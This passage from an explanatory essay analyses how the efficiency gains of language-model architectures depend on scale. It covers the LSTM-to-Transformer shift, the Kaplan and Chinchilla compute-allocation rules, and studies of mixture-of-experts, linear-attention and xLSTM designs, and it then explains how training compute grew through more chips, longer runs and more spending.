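The second set of experiments varied the amount of compute. The team trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers in many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, all on the same collection of web text. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

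These differences look tiny, but they compound. Suppose the reducible part of the loss, meaning everything above the floor, follows

old design: A × C^(−a)

new design: B × C^(−b)

where C is compute and A and B are constants. If someone trains the old design with compute C, the new design can match it with some smaller amount, C′, for which

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

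and the gain is the old design's compute divided by the new one's:

gain = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The first factor is a constant. If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with C for as long as the power laws hold.

For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 1.9, and a million times more multiplies it by 48. The paper reports a gain of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to get from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4. Since 100 to the power 0.28 is 3.6, the formula gives a gain of 7.9 × 3.6, or about 28x, at the lower loss.

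That match only checks the algebra, because the gains come from the same curves. Even the 29x figure seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the experiment had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or only about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

In the formula, C is the compute of the old design, here the LSTM. But developers actually trained Transformers, so we know the Transformer's compute and have to estimate how much an LSTM would have needed to match its performance. As a function of the Transformer's compute, the gain grows with an exponent of b/a − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

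The modern and Retro Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the gain from one to the other changes little as compute grows. If the small difference is real, a millionfold increase in compute would raise a 1.33x gain to about 2.4x. Choosing SGD or AdamW hardly affected the exponent either, although training with SGD was less stable. Among the designs that Gundlach and colleagues trained, only the change from LSTM to Transformer altered the exponent much.

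### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The paper's other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, which required no change to the network. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws (Kaplan et al.) recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule instead increases model size and data at about the same rate.

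In the version of Kaplan's rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, this rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while their Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

The same formula estimates the loss each choice would produce:

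loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan's split adds 0.06 to the floor because of the model's limited size and 0.37 because of limited data. The Chinchilla split adds 0.14 and 0.17, which is a lower total. Under Kaplan's rule, the model is so large that making it larger hardly helps, while it has seen far too little text.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the better rule saves. It gives these values:

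| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |

The two rules give almost the same result around 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan's team had tested, and then diverge. At very large budgets, most of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule comes from a lack of data, and it falls with an exponent of about 0.076, compared with 0.154 under the Chinchilla rule. The earlier formula gives an exponent of 1 − 0.076/0.154, or about 0.51, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute.

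Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed-length warm-up period. The gain therefore comes from correcting a mistake and should not count as progress in architecture. The estimate of its size also assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly.

### Adding up the gains from 2012 to 2023

To reconstruct the history, Gundlach and colleagues combined the LSTM and Transformer curves, the Chinchilla formula, and their own ablation results, scaling down the ablation results to allow for overlap. They added a 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other people's work. For each year, they calculated the total gain at the compute used by a typical notable model.

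The latest revision of the paper estimates a gain of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from two scale-dependent changes, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. Together they account for nearly 1,300x, and everything else contributes about 2.6x. The total is well below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated statistically, and better data may explain part of the difference.

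The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave 6,930x for the same period and 21,400x for 2017 to 2025. Much of the commentary, including Epoch AI's explanation of the result, uses those older figures.

A gain of 2.1x a year is faster than Moore's Law, but it applies only to developers whose training runs grew along with everyone else's. At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20x, which falls short of Moore's Law. The Transformer's 7.9x gain, doubled for a mixture of experts, accounts for about 16x of that.

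Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar comparison at a larger budget. On the first version's figures, the 21,400x efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks to 155x if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the remaining 155x comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a group that already used Transformers in 2017 and never increased its budget would have gained very little.

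The 3,360x gain depends on both the Transformer and bigger compute budgets, so it makes little sense to divide it between them. The Transformer would have been a useful improvement of less than tenfold at the budgets of small experiments, and bigger budgets would have achieved far less with LSTMs. Nobody actually saved that much, because no company would have spent a thousand times as much to train an LSTM. Researchers would have looked for a better design instead, or at least a better LSTM.

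### Progress depends on the reference design

The formula also accounts for the 63% yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for a series of models in which only the compute grows. The models' advantage over an LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.39, so compute needs to grow only about 3.5-fold a year for a 63% rise. Their advantage over dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, does not grow. Their advantage over a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule changes at a varying rate as compute grows, because the gain from the Chinchilla rule first shrinks and then grows.

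All of these rates are correct, but they serve different purposes. The LSTM is a reasonable reference for a historian measuring how far the field has come since 2012. To estimate how much better next year's methods will be than today's, a forecaster has to use the best current design as the reference.

Byrnes suspects that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage, but this is hard to test with published models. In Epoch AI's account, Anson Ho, whose 2024 study produced that halving time, says that statistical studies tend to assume that gains do not depend on scale, while studies that compare models of similar capability have too little data to detect whether they do.

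### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest Transformers in the experiment used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A typical notable model of 2023 used roughly ten thousand times as much, and an LSTM would have needed more than a thousand times more compute than that model to match it. The 3,360x figure depends on both power laws holding over that whole range, which they may not. Epoch AI points out that the scale dependence could change with scale, and that the researchers used small models because they had little compute.

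Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes affect the total by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total for 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. Holding the formula's constants fixed instead gives a range of 17x to 2.16 million x. That range overstates the method's uncertainty, because it also moves the curves away from the losses the team measured, but even the narrower range spans a factor of 74. The two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular total.

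The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. The team tuned the learning rate by testing eight values at each of 11 sizes in short runs and fitting a trend to the best ones. But they took most other settings from a 2017 recipe for an LSTM with 10 million parameters and did not adjust them for each size.

That recipe used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. With far more text available, dropout did more harm than good, and removing it lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's scaling curve, an improvement of that size normally takes about eight times as much compute, so changing this one setting improved the LSTM by as much as the Transformer's entire advantage at small scale.

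If other settings are equally far from ideal, the gap could shrink, and if the best settings change with size, the slope could change too. The paper acknowledges both possibilities. It also notes that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few people have made the same effort for LSTMs. The team also tested an LSTM with two layers instead of one, and it did worse at every size. But this doesn't show what would work best in a network thousands of times larger, which would be very unlikely to have only one layer.

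The Transformer's exponent is better supported, because it is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and similar data. The Chinchilla team found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data, so exponents depend on more than network design. Gundlach and colleagues used one collection of text throughout and ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that data was the larger source of gains in small runs. Patel and Han suspected that filtering data matters less in large runs, and Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

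### Studies that found parallel curves

Before this experiment, most of the evidence suggested that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a Baidu study that used about 50 years of GPU time, is the best-known example. The researchers trained models on growing portions of a dataset and chose the best model size for each. For predicting words, LSTMs had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066, as recurrent highway networks, a related design with a different internal structure. Two quite different speech recognition systems also shared an exponent, 0.30. The researchers concluded that better architectures shift the error but don't seem to affect how fast it falls as the data grows.

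The Baidu exponents describe the effect of more data, and those of Gundlach and colleagues the effect of more compute. The difference matters because two designs can learn equally well from extra data while one of them needs a much bigger network to do it. The Baidu results show a small sign of this. As the data grew, the best size for a two-layer LSTM grew as data to the power 0.69, and for a four-layer LSTM as data to the power 0.78. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, their identical data exponents become slightly different compute exponents, 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is too small to matter much, but it shows that two designs can improve at the same rate with more data and at different rates with more compute.

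The study also couldn't have detected an advantage for Transformers, because all its language models were recurrent, meaning they processed text in order and carried a memory forward, as an LSTM does.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022). They trained three translation systems of about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million pairs of sentences. One was a standard Transformer with an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Another kept the Transformer encoder but used an LSTM as its decoder. The third was a Transformer with only a decoder, like the GPT models. A single scaling exponent fitted all three, so a slightly worse architecture could match a better one by training on a fixed multiple of the data, however low the target loss.

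This is the strongest evidence against the idea that LSTMs scale worse, but half of the hybrid was still a Transformer, so its LSTM did not have to read and remember the original sentence unaided. A fixed memory should be the greatest handicap in that task. The experiment also varied the amount of data while keeping model size fixed, so it gives no scaling exponent for compute. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for very different classes of architecture.

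Droppo and Elibol compared complete LSTMs with complete Transformers and measured compute. They trained the models on recordings of voice commands to Amazon devices to predict the next moments of sound. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the Transformers, so halving it took about 64 times more compute for an LSTM and about 34 times more for a Transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformers were set to overtake them as the models grew.

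Because of that crossing, a small test of these speech models would have picked the LSTM, which falls behind as scale increases. This is an exception to the suggestion by Hestness and colleagues that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same ranking at larger scales.

The speech results support Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but suggest that it grows more slowly. Droppo and Elibol used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, so incomplete tuning also affects their exponents. Taken at face value, those exponents imply that the advantage grows as compute to the power of 1 − 0.167/0.197, or about 0.15, compared with 0.28 in the text experiments. A millionfold increase in compute would then multiply the advantage by about 8 instead of 48.

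## Has any architecture since the Transformer changed the trend?

Architectures have improved somewhat since the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Most changes to it have gained little or nothing, but mixture-of-experts designs seem to cut training compute about sevenfold in large runs, and their advantage grows with scale. Other designs need far fewer computing resources to process long texts, a gain that measures of training efficiency mostly don't capture. Still, no later design has shown an advantage over the Transformer that grows as quickly with scale as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

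### Most changes did not carry over

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase. They started from a model with 223 million parameters, kept the training settings fixed, and held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance.

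The changes that helped were mostly either minor, such as newer activation functions, or designs that ran more slowly or stored more parameters. Mixture of experts also helped. Several of the successful changes came from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software.

Narang and colleagues checked whether they had implemented the failed designs badly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and nearly all did worse than the baseline. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for that design's results, but it is weak evidence about the others.

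Researchers have to test an architecture at several sizes to see whether it improves faster with scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at several sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain Transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the plain Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

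Tay and colleagues found that the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, scaled poorly. Tripling the compute per pass lowered its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while the plain Transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. They trained every model for the same number of steps regardless of size, so their slopes aren't comparable with the compute-optimal exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

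Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent, have since repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes (they count 20 by including the unmodified model) at 1.2 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Six looked better than the unmodified model and six looked worse. With so many tests, some changes will look good by luck, and only two improvements passed a stricter threshold that allows for this. One of the two, which changes where the network normalises its numbers, then failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters.

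Their results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than the paper's title. Seven promising changes and combinations of changes scored 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the unmodified model. Enlarging the unmodified model from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, with the same amount of text, had added only 1.6 points, so the best combination helped about as much as making the model two and a half times larger. However, the team compared all seven with a single run of the 3-billion-parameter baseline, and if that run happened to score low, all seven would look better than they are. The larger model was also trained on only about eight tokens per parameter, so the extra size probably helped less than it would have with more text.

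Some of the failures would have been easy to miss in a comparison that reported only loss, as many architecture comparisons do. When Zhao and colleagues replaced attention's usual weighting function with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, the loss rose by only 2.4% but the average benchmark score fell by 16 points.

### Mixture of experts

Most of the parameters in a dense Transformer belong to the networks that process each token after attention. A mixture of experts replaces each of these networks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The model can then store far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

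Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, built a model of this kind at the Chinese company Ant Group. Each expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 384 numbers, or about 2.4 million parameters. The published totals work out if 19 of the model's 20 layers contain experts:

| | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one layer | 385 | 13 |
| Parameters in those experts | 908 million | 31 million |
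| Expert parameters in 19 layers | 17.3 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Attention and other parts | 0.25 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Whole model | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion |

The team trained this model and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, because it used all 6.1 billion parameters for each token, while the mixture of experts used 0.85 billion. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture of experts had a slightly higher benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0. But it did much worse on BBH, a hard reasoning test, with 35.7 against 48.0.

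Tian and colleagues also trained more than 300 smaller models to see how the gain changes with scale. They found that it grows when each token uses a smaller share of the experts, and also when the compute budget increases. In their fitted formula, with 3.1% of the experts active, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26. The formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
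|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.6x |
| 10²² | 7.2x |
| 10²⁵ | 14x |

(The paper doesn't state the bases of its logarithms. These figures use base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduce its claim of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP.)

A mixture of experts changes the slope, but only modestly. By comparison, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The last row of the table is a long extrapolation, because the main experiments stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the only larger test used the one pair of models.

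The team fitted its curves without subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, but this probably doesn't explain the growing advantage. A better design's loss is closer to this unavoidable loss, so failing to subtract it should make the better design's curve look flatter, not steeper.

In 2022, by contrast, Clark and colleagues concluded that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's fixed dataset, because a mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model at the same compute budget. If they are right, developers who run short of text will benefit less from the design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also derives conditions under which adding experts does little to steepen the scaling curve, because it mainly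 changes the constants in the scaling law and not its exponents.

A gain of this size matters for the comparison with hardware. Gundlach and colleagues allowed a constant 2x for mixture of experts, and Byrnes allowed up to 3x. Replacing Byrnes's 3x with 7x raises his total since 2018 from 9x to 21x, or about 1.46x a year. The 3.7x gain from newer model recipes between 2019 and 2025 excludes mixture of experts, because the newest recipe was for a dense model. The formula gives 3.6x for mixture of experts at the same budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and multiplying the two gains produces about 13x in six years, or 1.54x a year.

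Either calculation puts model-side progress roughly level with Moore's Law (1.41x a year) instead of slightly below it. Both estimates are probably too high, because gains from separate improvements tend to overlap when developers combine them.

### Alternatives to full attention

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this.

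In sparse attention, the model compares each token with only some of the earlier tokens. Comparing it with 2,000 instead of 100,000 cuts the number of comparisons 50-fold. The model still has to pick the right tokens without using much compute, and it usually has to keep the rest in memory in case a later token needs them.

Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running total. In the simplest version, the weight that a token gives to an earlier one is its query, q, multiplied by the earlier token's key, k. The output is then the sum of (q · k) × v over all earlier tokens, where v is each token's value. Because q is the same in every term, the model can move it outside the sum and keep a single table of the total of k × v, updated with each token. The table stays the same size, so each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. But many tokens have to share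 the table, and the information about them can get mixed together.

State-space models such as Mamba also keep a memory of fixed size. At each token the model updates its memory, h, by the rule

new h = a × old h + b × x

where x is the input, a controls how much of the memory to keep and b controls how much of the input to add. In Mamba, a and b depend on the current token, so the model can ignore a filler word and hold on to a name.

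An LSTM's gates do something similar, but they also depend on the previous hidden state, so the network can't work out one step before finishing the last. Mamba's a and b don't depend on the memory. Two updates in a row therefore collapse into one of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂ × a₁) × h₀ + (a₂ × b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂)

A chip can combine neighbouring pairs of updates all along the passage at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This lets Mamba train on a whole passage in parallel, as a Transformer does.

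xLSTM applies much the same idea to the LSTM. Its developers include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with dense Transformers in 672 training runs, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. With the same compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss throughout that range. (Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and they based the training recipe for both designs on one written for xLSTM.)

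xLSTM needs less compute than the Transformer to reach the same loss, but its loss does not fall faster as compute grows. At 22 tokens per parameter, loss fell with an exponent of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. Taken literally, these exponents mean that xLSTM's compute advantage shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute. The fits also leave out irreducible loss, which could account for part of the difference between the exponents.

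A falling lead would make sense, because xLSTM saves compute by doing without attention, which takes up a smaller share of the compute in wider networks. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM and the best Transformer of a given size perform about equally well, but each xLSTM parameter takes less compute to train. By Droppo and Elibol's count of multiplications, attending to 8,192 tokens adds up to 133% to the rest of the work in a layer of width 1,024, but only 33% at a width of 4,096 and 8% at 16,384. A larger model therefore saves proportionally less compute by dropping attention if the text stays the same length, though the saving grows again with longer texts.

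Even an offset is a clear improvement on the Performer, which fell further behind the Transformer as it grew. Linear-time designs now seem able to keep up with the Transformer on loss. But Beck and colleagues didn't test how scale affects performance on particular tasks. A model with a fixed memory might be bad at retrieving exact details from a long document even if its average loss is good.

Hybrids address this weakness by keeping some layers of full attention. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poli and colleagues in which hybrids improved on Transformers, and one by Shen and colleagues in which purely linear designs scaled about as well as Transformers. Several developers have since used hybrids in large open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use a form of linear attention in about three quarters of their layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3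 models combine Mamba layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers. This adoption suggests that the designs are useful, but it isn't evidence of a steeper training curve, because developers have good reason to adopt them just to process long texts with less compute.

### Savings that training figures miss

When a Transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the KV cache, can need more memory than the model's parameters. A Transformer with the 24 layers and width of 2,048 that Zhao and colleagues used would have 1.2 billion parameters, which take up 2.4 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. If it kept a separate set of keys and values for each of its 32 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), its cache would need about 0.2 megabytes per token at the same precision, or 20 gigabytes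 for a text of 100,000 tokens.

Their model actually uses grouped-query attention, in which four heads share each set of keys and values. This cuts the cache from 20 gigabytes to 5 but barely changes the number of operations in training, so a study that counts FLOP would record almost no gain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes this as one step in a series. In 2019, multi-query attention made all heads share one set, which saved memory but hurt performance. Grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, then recovered most of the loss. Byrnes considers these inventions very important but couldn't find a figure for their value.

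Designs with a fixed memory save more. In Beck and colleagues' tests on a single GPU, xLSTM took 30 to 50% less time than a Transformer of the same size to produce its first token after a 16,000-token prompt. Each later token took the same time regardless of prompt length. At 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM generated text faster than the smallest Transformer. The models served one user at a time in these tests, so the results don't show how much a company with many users would save.

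A mixture of experts involves the opposite trade. Ant Group's 17.5-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes for its parameters in 16-bit form, while the dense model that it matched needs 12. The designs therefore save quite different things:

| Design | Training operations | Memory | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About 7x fewer at 10²² FLOP | About 3x more for parameters | Little direct effect |
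| Grouped-query attention | Almost unchanged | Cache 4x smaller in the example | Easier to fit in memory |
| Sparse attention | Fewer when texts are long | Usually the same cache | Fewer comparisons per token |
| Linear and state-space designs | Fewer, mostly when texts are long | Fixed, however long the text | Constant work per token |

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. The Transformer is a good example, although luck was not the only reason it succeeded.

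The Transformer suits GPUs because its training can run in parallel. A Transformer layer processes a whole passage with a few very large multiplications of grids of numbers, which GPUs do well and tensor cores do even faster. A chip training an LSTM can fill some of its idle time by working on many passages at once, but it still has to go through each one in order.

Progress in chips and progress in architecture are therefore not independent. If researchers had stayed with LSTMs, they would probably have wasted much of the speed that chipmakers added after 2017. Chipmakers, in turn, now design chips for the Transformers their customers train. Byrnes suspects that GPUs have become better suited to Transformers since 2019 in ways that their peak speeds don't fully reflect. A forecaster who multiplies a hardware trend by an architecture trend assumes that researchers will keep finding designs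 that suit the chips.

Mixture of experts fits current chips less well. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Each token needs two operations per parameter, so the chip has to use each parameter for around 300 tokens at a time to stay busy. In Ant Group's model, the router sends each token to 12 of 384 experts, so each expert receives on average only one token in 32, and the chip would need about 9,600 tokens at a time. Training batches are large enough for that, but a company running the finished model needs many simultaneous users to reach it. The experts are also often on different chips, which then have to exchange tokens.

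A model that uses fewer operations can still train more slowly. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the largest Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, used a third fewer operations per pass than the largest plain Transformer but completed 0.8 training steps a second, compared with 1.3. Tay and colleagues caution that they had scaled up the Switch Transformer poorly. Tian and colleagues counted only theoretical operations, so their sevenfold gain doesn't mean training takes a seventh of the time or costs a seventh as much.

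The hardware lottery may also hide how much faster progress could be. No one will pay to build different chips for a design unless it is much better than the Transformer, and researchers are unlikely to find out how good it is without large experiments on those chips.

### What published tests could miss

The companies that train the largest models keep many of their methods secret. In the 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", which are often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). Ten of the small gains would multiply to about 6x if they didn't overlap.

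Amodei is in a position to know, but nobody outside the companies can check his claim. His definition also covers more than architecture, including ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which Byrnes thinks people may count twice. The open models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have described in detail are still recognisable descendants of the Transformer, but companies may have discovered more unusual designs that they haven't published.

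Small experiments could also miss a design that helps only in large runs. Zhao and colleagues tested hyper-connections and attention residuals, two changes to how information passes between layers. Their inventors had reported benefits in much larger models, but both changes made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse. The result for hyper-connections is weak evidence about the original design, because the team's software supported only part of it. Attention residuals raised the loss by 13%, an increase so large that a difference in implementation or training settings seems a more likely cause than scale alone.

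New architectures can also fare worse at larger scale. The Evolved Transformer lost its early lead as it grew, and three of the 13 configurations that Zhao and colleagues tried at 3 billion parameters failed to train. A design that does badly in small tests therefore shouldn't be assumed to improve at scale.

But even a modest advantage that appears only at larger scales could matter. If a design matched the efficiency of today's best at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then gained on it as quickly as a mixture of experts gains on a dense model, it would need a quarter of the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. An academic group testing it at 10¹⁹ FLOP would still report no improvement.

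## If chips improved slowly, why did training compute keep growing?

Training compute kept growing mainly because developers spent more money to run more chips for longer. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4x to 5x a year, while the amount a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4x to 1.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth.

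The compute of a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. For AlexNet, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplies two GPUs by 1.58 trillion operations a second, an assumed utilisation of 33% and five and a half days of training, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the network's operations directly gives nearly the same total. (The earlier figure of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ is about half as large because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.)

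### How fast did it grow?

Until about 2010, training compute grew without much extra spending. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that it doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the pace of Moore's Law. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that in the decades before GPUs, computing power per dollar rose about as fast as computing power per chip, so the cost of training a network stayed roughly the same.

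Then the trend broke. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time of the largest runs since 2012 at just 3.4 months. Later studies with more data found slower growth:

| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time (months) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
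| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

OpenAI studied only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 and found that from late 2015 a few companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. OpenAI's trend line ran from ordinary models such as AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so it included a one-time jump in budgets as part of a steady trend. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov started from AlphaGo Zero instead and found that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, which came almost three years later, used only 1.5 times as much compute. Separating the large models from the ordinary ones explains both results, although Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first chose the large models by intuition, and they had only 16 of them.

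In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data and recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4x to 5x a year. For the ten largest models, including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2x a year to 3.3x. As a check, Epoch AI extended a trend of 4x a year from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. The trend gives 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10²⁵ at Gemini Ultra's, compared with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for the models themselves.

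The largest training run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.3x a year. If the 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI reported had continued, the largest run by then would have been about 50,000 times larger than Grok 4. Within two months of OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that growth at that pace would soon become unaffordable, and the pace did not last.

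### One year's growth, split into parts

Epoch AI estimated how fast each part of the formula has grown since 2018 in the ten largest models. The starting values in this example are invented, but the growth factors are Epoch AI's:

| | First year | Next year | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 16,900 | 1.69 |
| Peak speed of each (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 1.41 × 10¹⁵ | 1.41 |
| Length of the run (days) | 60 | 92 | 1.53 |
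| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.65 |

On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two fifths of this growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Multiplying the three growth rates gives less than the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured for training compute as a whole, mainly because developers published different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.3x a year. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

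Faster chips usually cost more, so they raise compute per dollar by less than they raise speed. Compute for the largest training runs grew 4.2x a year while compute per dollar grew 1.4x to 1.5x, which implies that spending on each run grew about 2.8x to 3x a year. By this measure too, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute.

The effect of spending was even more obvious early in the deep learning boom. Thompson and colleagues report that moving neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs had made them about 35 times faster by 2012. They also report that the compute used by leading systems grew about 10x a year from 2012 to 2019, or ten-million-fold in total. That rate comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, so it is probably too high, but even 4.3x a year would give about 27,000-fold growth. AlexNet used two GPUs for five or six days. NoisyStudent, a 2019 image classifier,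 used about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days, or more than 500 times as many chip-days.

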